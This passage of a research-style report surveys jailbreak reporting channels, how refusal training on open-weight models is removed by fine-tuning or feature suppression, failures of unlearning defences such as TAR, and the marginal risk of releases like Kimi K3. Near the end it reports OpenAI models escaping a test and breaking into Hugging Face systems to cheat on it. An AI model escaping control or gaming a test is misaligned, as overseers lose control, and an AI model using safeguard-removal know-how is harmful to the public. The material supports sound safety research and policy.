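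FAR.AI has also published a fixed minimum standard, which *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026) describes as a baseline of attacks that any leading model should withstand. Using both a moving baseline and a fixed minimum seems better than choosing one. The moving baseline helps estimate what withdrawing a model would prevent, and the fixed minimum stops companies from citing another company's neglect to excuse their own.

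### Reporting a jailbreak

Someone who finds a flaw in ordinary software can report it to the CERT Coordination Center, which has handled such reports since 1988. The center tells the affected companies, gives them time to fix the flaw, and then publishes an advisory, so no single company can keep the flaw secret indefinitely. No established equivalent exists for jailbreaks. Barton-Cooper and Gleave, who both find jailbreaks, describe the channels that existed in August 2026 as badly inadequate.

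OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a real way to report jailbreaks. Both ran bounty programmes for jailbreaks that help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, but participants had to be accepted and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Under Anthropic's terms, participants can't discuss a jailbreak without permission, even after the company has fixed it. It is unclear whether they may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. The companies grade the reports themselves by criteria they don't publish, and they have an obvious interest in calling a jailbreak minor.

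After the suspension, Anthropic opened a much better channel for cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing anything, report it to other companies, and publish it after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. But Anthropic doesn't pay for submissions, and the channel covers only one model and one subject. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that government pressure explains the difference between the two channels, since the biological and chemical risks are at least as serious.

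Google, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google asks people to use the feedback buttons in its products instead, saying that fixing such problems takes long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute this because some defences can learn to block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI, then called xAI, about a universal jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

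Jailbreaks are also harder to disclose safely than most software flaws. A software company can usually fix a flaw, and publishing the details then does little harm to customers who have installed the update. But a classifier trained to block one jailbreak may miss a reworded version, and if the jailbreak produced working instructions for a weapon, those stay dangerous after the company has fixed the model. These risks justify keeping the prompts and answers secret, but not a permanent ban on saying that the jailbreak existed.

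People who test hosted models also have less legal protection than people who test ordinary software. They can often examine ordinary software on their own computers, but they have to test a hosted model on the company's servers, where asking for harmful material breaks the terms of use. Many software companies promise not to take action against researchers who follow their reporting rules, a protection called *safe harbour*, but it may not apply to jailbreaks if the company's programme excludes them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave don't cite a case of a company suing someone for reporting a jailbreak, but the uncertainty alone could discourage people from reporting one. Companies also have a reason to leave reports unanswered, because a written record of a danger could help someone sue them for negligence.

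Barton-Cooper and Gleave want companies to publish their grading criteria and limit their non-disclosure agreements to the dangerous details. They also propose an independent clearing house that would grade each jailbreak, notify every affected company and the relevant governments at the same time, and allow limited time for a fix. In the Fable 5 case, the clearing house could have given Anthropic and the White House the same assessment before either took a public position. In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports about AI models to the CERT Coordination Center. AI companies don't have to respond to the reports.

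## Can safeguards on open-weight language models be made to last?

A developer can't repair a model on other people's computers, so an open-weight model's protection has to be in the weights at release and survive whatever people later do to them. So far, nobody has built refusals that survive a determined attempt to remove them. Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model has worked much better in small experiments, but it also has a serious weakness.

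Researchers use *tampering* to mean changes that weaken a model's safeguards, intentionally or not. *Tamper resistance* is how well the safeguards withstand such changes.

### Why refusals come off so easily

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) points out that anyone running an open-weight model can trivially switch off its safety classifiers. Removing refusal training takes a little more work because that training changes the model's weights. But refusal training leaves the model's knowledge almost intact, and much of its effect is on the first few words of a reply. Fine-tuning a model to comply therefore only has to change how it responds to requests, which takes far fewer examples than teaching it a subject such as chemistry or programming. Refusal also depends largely on a narrow feature of the model's internal activity,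 which someone with the weights can suppress.

People can even weaken refusals by accident. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer emails changes the same weights that produce the refusals, and nothing in the emails trains the model to refuse. Casper's group lists harmless fine-tuning like this among the changes that can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe at release.

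### The safety gap

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) measured the *safety gap*, the difference in a model's dangerous ability before and after its refusals are removed. They tested Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion.

They knew of no test that pairs real requests for weapons help with expert answers, and publishing one would be risky. So they multiplied two substitutes:

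effective dangerous ability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy test (WMDP), which asks harmless multiple-choice questions that require expert knowledge close to the dangerous kind. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers.

On biology, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while versions with their refusals removed complied with up to 95%. Removing refusals hardly changed accuracy, which was about 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest. The safety gap widened with size in both families because larger models had more knowledge for refusals to withhold.

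If the smallest and largest Llama models both complied with 95% of requests, they would score about 0.52 and 0.81. These scores understate the difference between the models, because random guessing would get a quarter of the answers right. After a correction for guessing, the smallest model's accuracy falls from 55% to about 40%, and the largest model's from 85% to about 80%.

Most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 with their refusals in place, whatever their size. A developer that tests models only in this state could easily conclude that a much more knowledgeable successor is no more dangerous to release.

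The product is only a rough measure. A model that picks the right answer from four options may still write useless instructions, so Dombrowski and colleagues accept that they may have overestimated the danger. The comparison before and after the safeguards were removed is more convincing than the scores themselves, since the same test shows that the model already had the knowledge.

Removing safeguards can also damage a model. An AI judge rated fine-tuned versions' answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse than the originals', though the loss was smaller in larger models. Suppressing the refusal feature had little effect on quality. Multiple-choice accuracy didn't reveal the damage from fine-tuning, so such a test alone can make a modified model look more useful than it is. A careful person can mostly avoid the damage, so it isn't a dependable safeguard.

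### Making a model forget

If refusals only hide dangerous knowledge, developers can try to train the finished model to lose it, which researchers call *unlearning*. They collect text on the unwanted subject and train the model to handle it badly, often by pushing the model's internal activity on that text toward random noise. They also train the model on other text to try to preserve the rest of its knowledge and abilities.

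Unlearned models do well on ordinary tests, but the knowledge they were meant to lose is usually easy to recover. Tse and colleagues describe unlearning as obscuring hazardous knowledge more than removing it, and report that training on as few as ten unrelated examples has broken leading methods. Ten examples about other subjects can't teach a model virology, so a model that regains its virology knowledge after such training must have retained it.

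Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2025), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, tried to make unlearning last by rehearsing the attack during training. Their method, TAR, dates from 2024 and was for a time the most promising defence of its kind. It works roughly as follows:

1. The developer applies ordinary unlearning to the model.
2. A program simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps (a step is one small update to the weights).
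3. The program measures how much dangerous knowledge the attacked version has recovered, then adjusts the weights from before the attack so that a similar attack would recover less.
4. The same adjustment also rewards the model for staying good at ordinary tasks. The program then repeats the process from step 2, 750 times in all, with varied attacks.

In symbols, the training looks for weights θ that minimise

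*a* × average of *L*₁(attack(θ)) + *b* × *L*₂(θ)

Here attack(θ) is the model after a simulated attack. *L*₁ is low when that model still fails on the dangerous subject, and *L*₂ is low when the defended model still works well on everything else. The numbers *a* and *b* set how much each goal counts.

The choice of *L*₁ was crucial. An earlier method rewarded the defended model for maximizing the attacker's errors. The model learned to produce enormous errors in the first few steps of an attack, but the attacker quickly recovered. Tamirisa's team instead rewarded uncertainty, so that the attacked model would spread its probabilities evenly over possible next words. This eventually held the attack back through all 64 steps.

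The team then tried 26 fine-tuning attacks on a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. RMU is a widely used unlearning method that doesn't include TAR's rehearsals.

| Defence | General knowledge | WMDP biology, before attacks | WMDP biology, average after attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 70.5 | 70.5 |
| RMU | 65.8 | 31.2 | 64.9 |
| TAR | 54.7 | 28.1 | 35.2 |
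| Random guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |

RMU looked almost as good as TAR before the models were attacked, but TAR held up far better on average under attack. TAR also reduced general knowledge by about 13 points. An average over attacks is a poor guide to security because an attacker can keep whichever attempt works best, and four of the 26 attacks brought TAR's biology score back to 60% or more. Tamirisa and colleagues acknowledged that the method was sensitive to attacks unlike those in its training, and expected later work to fix this.

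Outside testers soon found TAR weaker still. Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, reran attacks from the original evaluations of TAR and a similar defence called RepNoise. Repeating an attack with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples among other things, was sometimes enough to break either defence. Small changes to the fine-tuning settings or the wording of the test prompts also made the defences look much worse. An early version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps, but the published version claims resistance to hundreds of steps.

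Casper's group found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but that even the best defences last only several hundred steps when other researchers attack them. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*.

### Twenty-one models and nine kinds of tampering

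Papers on tamper resistance have used such different attacks and tests that readers could rarely compare their results. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Tseng and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Eight involved further training, two of them on harmless data only, and the ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran. The models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Mistral families and had up to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of one Llama model to which other researchers had added defences.

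For each pairing of model and attack, the team tried 40 combinations of settings. An AI judge scored the tampered model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, based on whether they complied and how specific and convincing they were. The team kept the settings that gave the highest score, as long as the model lost no more than 10% of its original score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without that limit, some attacks produced models that complied with every request but could do very little. One Qwen3 model's score on the general test fell from 59% to 18%.

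All 21 models failed, each scoring above 0.74 for harmfulness under at least one attack within the limit. Companies' ordinary safety training didn't consistently help either. The finished versions of Qwen3 were somewhat harder to corrupt than the base versions, but the finished Llama models generally ended up more harmful than their base versions, apparently because they wrote better answers once they stopped refusing.

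Of the five defended versions, two did slightly better than the undefended model. TAR lowered the worst-case score by 0.12, but the defended model scored only about 18% on the general test before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended one. Most of that drop came from wrong answers, and part came from failing to give answers in the requested format. CRL, which disrupts the model's internal activity on harmful requests, preserved the model's general ability and reduced the damage from harmless fine-tuning (from 0.35 to 0.26). It made no difference against deliberate attacks, where the average score was 0.85 with or without it.

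Hossain and colleagues also applied seven defences to three models. Most barely changed the results. Against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data, a defence called Booster cut one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 after the team tuned the settings. Booster could help a company worried about a few bad examples in its training data, but it wouldn't stop someone who wants to remove a model's safeguards, because it failed against the full-strength attack.

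These results are a little unfair to TAR, whose creators designed it mainly to suppress knowledge and reported only modest gains for refusals. The judge also didn't check whether the harmful answers were correct. But TamperBench is the best available test of whether refusals survive, and it shows that they clearly don't in models of this size.

### Leaving the dangerous text out

Filtering the training data avoids the problem of hidden knowledge, because the model never learns the removed material. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested how long this protection lasts. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on the same 550 billion tokens of text, except for what their filters removed.

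The filter had two stages. A program first searched each training document for terms from a list that an AI model had compiled from about 24,000 documents related to biological threats. The program kept every document containing fewer than two of the terms, which was more than 90% of the total. A small classifier then screened the rest to determine which to remove. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model. In the strictest version, the team skipped the classifier and removed every document containing two or more of the terms, about 8% of the documents in the main training run.

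The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one on general tests, but no better than chance on a version of the WMDP biology questions that prevented them from comparing the possible answers. The team then attacked the filtered models by fine-tuning them on about 300 million tokens of threat-related biology text. They were still substantially resistant after 10,000 steps, more than ten times what the team's comparison defences withstood. Fine-tuning on unrelated text didn't bring the knowledge back either, though it quickly undid a defence called circuit breaking, which scrambles a finished model's internal activity on dangerous subjects.

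This is by far the best result yet, but 10,000 steps isn't a large obstacle in itself. The attack took about 17 hours on two high-end chips, and O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone able to run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands. Casper's group thinks such an attack might cost only tens of dollars. The attacker's need for training data is a better reason for optimism. Making the WMDP questions and their accompanying text cost more than $200,000, and that material is fairly harmless. Good data on how to build a real weapon would probably require rarer experts. Nobody has measured how much of that data an attacker would need, so this barrier is plausible but not yet demonstrated.

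The attacker may also be able to skip the training and put the missing text in the prompt. O'Brien's team wrote 1,000 biology questions, each with its answer in the summary of a particular scientific paper. The filtered models did badly without the summary but well when it was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking stopped the models from using the summary. But all the defences failed when the team combined fine-tuning with the summaries.

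O'Brien's team replies that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could have found it without the model, so the model adds little. That is true of these questions, which the team designed to be trivial for a non-expert who has the summary. It is less reassuring for a project that involves finding the right papers, reconciling them and working out why an experiment failed. A model that was never trained on the subject may be bad at all of this, even with a search tool. Casper's group knew of no direct test of whether such a model, given a search tool, does worse on this work than one trained on the subject. That test would be among the most useful experiments on filtering.

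Filtering also doesn't suit every danger. O'Brien's team suggests that it works better against weapons knowledge than against offensive text because helping with a pathogen takes precise facts found in only a small share of documents, while being abusive or agreeing to a harmful request takes no special facts. Hacking poses a different problem because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Results also depend on the details of the filter. Casper's group cites research that found filtering ineffective on OpenAI's gpt-oss, and notes that companies rarely publish enough about their filters for anyone to work out why one failed.

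Teaching a model falsehoods about the dangerous subject hasn't worked as a substitute. When O'Brien's team trained filtered models on rewritten documents full of false biology, the models often did better on the test, perhaps because even false information helped them guess.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, made filtering more precise by removing individual words and phrases from training documents instead of whole documents. They trained models with up to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject. If a news report about a war contains two sentences on a disease, their method removes only those sentences.

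For the largest model, the filtering had the same effect as cutting the computing power used to learn medicine by a factor of 7,000, compared with only about 30 for removing whole documents. An attacker also needed about 13 times as much medical text to restore the largest filtered model's medical ability as to restore a model treated with RMU. The filtered model was also easier to train to refuse medical questions, which Rathi and Radford attribute to its ability to tell familiar material from unfamiliar. But these models are tiny by current standards, and nobody has shown that the method would keep knowledge of a real weapons subject out of a leading model without making it worse at ordinary biology.

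*Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026) describes a method meant to keep a released model from learning a chosen dangerous ability, even when someone trains it on new data. If the method worked, it would fix the main limitation of filtering, but it would need the sort of outside testing that TAR failed.

### Are larger models harder to strip?

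Larger models need more expensive hardware to fine-tune, but their refusals don't seem to be any harder to remove. In a smaller set of tests, Hossain's team fine-tuned a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on harmful examples, and it reached a harmfulness score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion version. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 0.86, compared with 0.81 for a smaller version. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) compares four recent open-weight models with their predecessors and finds that the newer models' refusals are not uniformly harder to remove.

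Attackers may gain more from removing the safeguards on a large model than on a small one. Dombrowski's group found that larger models lost less quality from fine-tuning and had more dangerous knowledge to expose. The hardware costs more, but only one group has to pay for it because that group can share the modified model.

Some defences against dangerous knowledge hold up better than others as models get bigger. In Rathi and Radford's experiments, filtering had a larger effect on what bigger models learned, but those models also needed less new text, relative to their original training, to recover the missing knowledge. Filtering weakened more slowly in this respect than unlearning did, so its advantage grew with model size. Their largest model was hundreds of times smaller than the biggest open-weight models, so the trend may not hold at that scale.

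### What a lasting safeguard would have to show

No safeguard in the weights can last forever, since someone with enough data and computing power could retrain any model. A realistic aim is to make removal more trouble than it is worth to most people who might attempt it. Qi, Wei and colleagues compare this with the ratings for household safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood 15 minutes of attack by an expert with a limited set of common burglary tools. The rating is useful because it specifies the tools and the time without implying that the safe can't be opened.

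A claim that a model's safeguards will last would need to specify how much money, computing power, skill and suitable data the attacker had. The developer would need to let outsiders choose the attacks, repeat them with different random seeds and report the worst result as well as the average. The tests should include attacks the defence wasn't trained against, and changes to the weights other than fine-tuning, which researchers have studied much less. If the defence relies on the model lacking certain knowledge, testers would also need to supply that knowledge, with and without further training, and set tasks harder than looking up an answer.

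The defended model would have to remain useful, or nobody would choose it over an undefended one. *TamperTest*, a framework presented in 2026, tracks safety and general ability throughout an attack and combines them into one score. Tracking them throughout can reveal a safeguard that fails early, or a moment when the model complies with harmful requests and is still capable, which a test at the end might miss. The single score needs careful interpretation, because if harmful fine-tuning makes a model useless, its general ability has collapsed but the defence has still prevented misuse.

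Developers rarely publish even the basic tests. When Casper's group reviewed leading open-weight models, gpt-oss was the only one they knew of whose developer had reported fine-tuning it to be harmful before release. Other developers could do the same now, without waiting for a better defence. If a model's refusals will probably be removed within days, its developer should decide whether to release it based on what it can do without them.

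## What changes once a capable model's weights are public?

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and outside testers found that the new version flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. Later that year it published the weights of gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues compared the two releases. If testers had found the same fault in gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI could have published a corrected version, but it couldn't have made anyone switch to it.

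### What the developer gives up

Once the weights are public, the developer can no longer withdraw the model, watch for misuse or close accounts. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, the company cut off every user within hours. A similar order could make the developer of a published model take down the official download page, but existing copies would still work.

After a model's weights are public, fixes mostly reach people who weren't misusing it, because anyone who wants to exploit a flaw can keep the old version. The developer also knows less about what to fix, because it receives no records of misuse from downloaded copies.

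Responsibility for harm also becomes harder to assign. Casper's group points out that open-weight models often pass through many hands, in several countries. One company may train a model, a hobbyist may fine-tune it, and someone else may compress it to fit on a laptop. If the model then behaves dangerously, any of them could have introduced the problem.

Honest users gain from the same permanence. One benefit of open weights, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, is that a provider can't change or retire a model people depend on.

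### Counting stripped models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (2025) surveyed altered language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models. A program searched the site for models whose names, tags or descriptions included words such as "uncensored", "abliterated" and "unfiltered". By 9 September 2025 it had found 8,608 repositories, each usually holding one model, from 1,303 accounts.

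The 8,608 search results aren't all different stripped models. The search terms included "roleplay", which also turns up models that play characters and may still refuse dangerous requests. Some of the busiest accounts convert other people's models into new formats, so one stripped model can appear several times.

To check whether the altered models really complied, the study tested 20 of them and five unaltered models on 50 harmful requests. The altered models complied fully or partly with 80% of the requests on average, compared with 19% for the unaltered ones. Some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as some with 70 billion. The selection favoured large, recent models from each family, so the 80% figure may not hold for the whole collection.

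Five accounts were responsible for 60.6% of the recorded downloads of altered models, and 20 accounts for 85.8%. Most of the suppliers seem to be individuals or small teams. All the repositories together had about 43 million recorded downloads, only slightly more than Alibaba's popular unaltered model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had alone.

WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 abliterated models in 2026, up from about 600 in 2024. The increase came as new software made abliteration possible for people with a cheap laptop and no expertise. This count covers only one way of removing refusals, so it can't be compared directly with the 8,608.

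We can't work out how many people use these models from the number of models or downloads. Hugging Face doesn't publish downloads per person, and one person may download a model again each time they run it on rented computers, or download it once and pass it to a hundred friends. The total also doesn't distinguish terrorists from counterterrorism researchers.

According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业* (2026), a Chinese article on Hugging Face's own summer report, 85.6% of public models on the site had fewer than 200 lifetime downloads, and 1.5% of repositories accounted for 99.2% of all downloads. If the 6,000 stripped models follow the same pattern, most are probably unused.

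### How far behind are they?

A model's abilities limit the harm it can do once its restrictions are removed, and the most capable models have consistently been hosted ones. AISI measured the gap in hacking ability by giving models 70 short tasks, from beginner to expert level, and longer simulated attacks. One of the simulated attacks, "The Last Ones", is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

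GLM-5.2, which Z.AI released in June 2026, did about as well on the short tasks as the best hosted models from four months earlier. On the simulated attack, it matched a hosted model from almost seven months earlier. AISI had found gaps of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. AISI treats the result on long attacks as weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of that kind. It also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models because it made no special effort to get the best performance out of them.

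Several stronger open-weight models have come out since. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the gap in general ability between open-weight and hosted models by finding the first day a public hosted model reached the same score as the open-weight one.

| Open-weight model | Weights published | Ability tested | Gap at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
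| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Simulated network attack | Just under 7 months |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) | 4 November 2026 | General | 64 days |
| Ergo (Amazon) | 1 December 2026 | General | 175 days |

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the usual gap between open and closed models at about four months. The gap is smallest on the day an open model is released, then grows until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro's gap had reached 93 days by 3 December.

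General ability is also an uncertain guide to hacking ability, particularly for this model. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from K3.1 Pro's training. The model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, which beat its predecessor but fell short of the 90.5% scored by a similar version without the precautions. Neither score measures how much of the missing ability someone could restore with further training.

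Hardware limits who can use the largest models. Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, has 2.8 trillion parameters, far too many for a home computer. But models just below that level are becoming easier to run. Meta says its Muse Spark Open, launched in October, can run on two high-end Mac desktops, according to Anews' *Meta unveils new open AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026).

### Kimi K3, before its weights came out

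Moonshot began offering Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and promised to release the weights by 27 July. UK AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the hosted version before the weights were due. They published the results on 23 July in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

One test gave AI models 41 known flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs web pages' code, and asked them to write programs that exploit the flaws. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never wrote an exploit that lets an attacker run any code on the target, which is the most serious outcome. The best models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average.

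In the simulated network attack "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the best American models reached 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. The institutes concluded that it could attack small, badly defended company networks by itself if someone gave it a way in. Real networks may be harder, because the simulated one had no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a deliberately built route through it. The security company Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* also found Kimi K3 much more reliable than GLM-5.2 over long sessions.

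Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out attacks in these tests, so someone who downloaded it for hacking might hardly need to remove them. The American models did better partly because the testers had switched off their outer safeguards, which ordinary customers can't do. A criminal might well prefer a model that reaches step 17 and never refuses to one that could reach step 28 but blocks the request.

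The tests came before the weights were public, when Moonshot could still have changed its plans. Moonshot then published the weights as promised, but under a restrictive licence, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*.

### Marginal risk in six steps

Whether a release like this is acceptable depends partly on what people could already do without it. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) adapted a method from computer security for estimating the added, or marginal, risk. In a summary for Stanford University's HAI institute, they criticise an MIT study of open models for not comparing them with hosted models or ordinary web searches.

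The method has six steps, which *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024) also lists. Here is how they might apply to Kimi K3 and a gang that breaks into small companies' networks:

1. Specify the threat. The gang has a stolen login for each company, some technical skill, and enough money to rent the hardware that Kimi K3 needs.
2. Estimate the existing risk without the new model. Gangs can already do this by hand. They can also download GLM-5.2, or try to jailbreak a hosted model.
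3. Consider the existing defences. Companies can install security updates and watch for suspicious logins. Providers can ban people who misuse hosted models.
4. Look for evidence of extra risk. Kimi K3 got six steps further than GLM-5.2 on average, and sometimes finished. AISI's runs with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85 each. If Kimi K3 cost the same, one success in ten would work out at $850, or about $42 for each hour a human expert would have needed.
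5. Ask how hard the extra risk is to defend against. A company can use the same model to find its own weaknesses first, but many small companies have nobody to do that.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties. The simulated network had no defenders, nobody had trained Kimi K3 specially for hacking, and a run on rented hardware may cost much more or less than $85.

On this evidence, the release probably made such break-ins somewhat cheaper for gangs that already had money and skill. It probably helped a lone beginner much less, because a beginner would struggle to run the model at all.

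Someone who accepts all the test results could still reach a different answer by choosing a different comparison in the second step. Kimi K3 adds a great deal compared with a world that has no open-weight models, but only freedom from bans compared with a fully jailbroken American model. When Kapoor and colleagues applied the method to earlier research, they found that studies often disagreed because they had covered different steps and made different assumptions. They also found too little evidence to settle the marginal risk for several kinds of misuse, including cyberattacks and biological weapons. Their review is from early 2024, before any of the models above existed.

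Judging each release by its marginal risk can also hide how much risk builds up over several releases. Suppose successive open-weight models reach steps 11, 17, 23 and 29 of an attack. Each later developer can truthfully say that its model adds only six steps to what was already public, but after three such releases, anyone can download a model that gets 18 steps further than the first. OpenAI's *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* warns of this and says developers should consider absolute risk as well.

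### Measuring the worst case first

To test gpt-oss before publishing it in 2025, OpenAI's researchers trained it to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. Developers had usually reported how often a model refused harmful requests, which is of little use if someone is going to remove the refusals.

The researchers imagined an attacker with expert staff, suitable data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, though not enough to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused, which did not damage its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, including laboratory procedures with mistakes inserted by another model. For hacking, they trained it on 264 puzzles from security competitions.

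The researchers compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a hosted OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, the altered model beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and did worse on the rest. On four outside tests, it did about as well as o3 on average, and three to five points better than the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek R1 with a browser. It fell short of human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures.

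The hacking training barely helped. Without hints, neither gpt-oss nor o3 could complete any of OpenAI's five simulated networks. The altered model failed mostly because it managed its time poorly and used its tools clumsily, and more hacking training didn't fix these problems.

OpenAI concluded that releasing gpt-oss would add a little biological risk and no significant new hacking ability, which contributed to its decision to publish the model. The researchers probably overstated what gpt-oss added compared with other open-weight models, because they didn't give those models the same training. But they may have underestimated the worst case, because their training sets were fairly small, their tools were simple, and they didn't try adding back the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out.

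This is still a much better basis for a decision than a refusal rate, because it shows both how dangerous the model could become and how much that adds to what is already available. But the reassuring result applies only to gpt-oss. Less than a year later, Kimi K3 completed a simulated network attack in a different test, though no one had trained it for misuse.

### The case for publishing

Supporters of open weights mostly talk about ownership. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, gives the example of a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for te reo Māori under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. Farmers in East Africa diagnose sick cassava plants with a model that works offline on a phone. He argues that no company was going to rent them these tools, and that they now don't need anyone's permission.

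Researchers also need weights, because many of the experiments on why refusals fail would have been impossible on a hosted model. Casper's group credits the release of DeepSeek R1 with allowing independent safety research on a model nearly as capable as the best. For a business or hospital with confidential records, the main attraction may be that it can keep everything it types on its own computers.

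Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case where public weights helped defenders. In July an AI agent broke into the company's systems and left a log of more than 17,000 actions. Staff tried to analyse the log with leading hosted models, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran GLM-5.2, whose weights are public, on their own computers and finished in hours what would usually take days. This also kept the attacker's data and the stolen passwords inside the company.

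The intruder turned out to be OpenAI's models, which had escaped from a test and were looking for a way to cheat on it, according to Mint's *OpenAI couldn't stop its own rogue AI. A Chinese model did*. Hugging Face stresses that its experience isn't an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Giving vetted defenders a less restricted hosted model would solve much of the problem, but only for those who had arranged access before the attack.

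### The case for limits

People who want limits on open weights worry mainly about the most capable models. AISI accepts the benefits of open weights but calls the release of a model with dangerous abilities a persistent and irreversible risk. It wants defenders to use the adaptation buffer, but a buffer of four months leaves little time to update a hospital's old software.

Anthropic has consistently argued that open-weight models lack adequate safeguards and could help with cyberattacks and biological misuse, according to @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*, a Japanese article on an analysis by the research firm RedMonk. In July, after the White House threatened to stop American companies from using Chinese models, Nvidia's chief executive published an open letter against restricting open models, and 235 companies had signed it by the end of that week. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI did not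 sign at first, but Google and OpenAI did the next day. Anthropic's and Nvidia's positions fit their commercial interests fairly well, since Anthropic sells access to hosted models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run a model.

Moonshot has taken a position between the two camps. It says it doesn't want to publish weights that would push hacking ability beyond the best that already exists anywhere. That standard would still allow a company to publish a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's or OpenAI's best. Anthropic and OpenAI offer those models to the public only with classifiers, monitoring and bans, none of which would come with downloaded weights.

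### What hosts, services and the law can still do

The developer has the most control just before release. Casper's group recommends staged release, in which a company first offers a model as a hosted service, watches how people use it, and then decides whether to publish the weights. Kimi K3 had such a stage, but it lasted only 11 days. RedMonk finds that the delay between announcing a model and publishing its weights has generally grown longer, though increasingly for commercial reasons rather than safety reviews.

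Websites that host models can remove them or restrict who may download them. Because 20 accounts supplied most of the downloads in the 2025 survey, removing a few popular repositories would inconvenience many casual users. But anyone with a copy could upload it elsewhere, and Weidmann, whose tool removes refusals, told NPR he is preparing in case sites take down models altered this way. Hosts would also have to decide what to remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* suggests limiting models trained specifically for harmful purposes, which would cover a model built to write scam messages but may not cover a general model that has lost its refusals.

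Companies that run open-weight models for paying customers have much more power, because they can add classifiers, keep records and close accounts, just as the provider of a hosted model can. In October 2025, only one of the 529 models on OpenRouter, a large service of this kind, was uncensored. These companies matter most for models the size of Kimi K3, which few people can run themselves. A determined group can still rent machines and install its own copy, and the company renting them out may not know what is running on them.

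Licences can forbid certain uses. They may influence a business that worries about being sued, but a criminal can ignore them. RedMonk notes that it is legally uncertain whether copyright covers model weights, which could make some licences hard to enforce.

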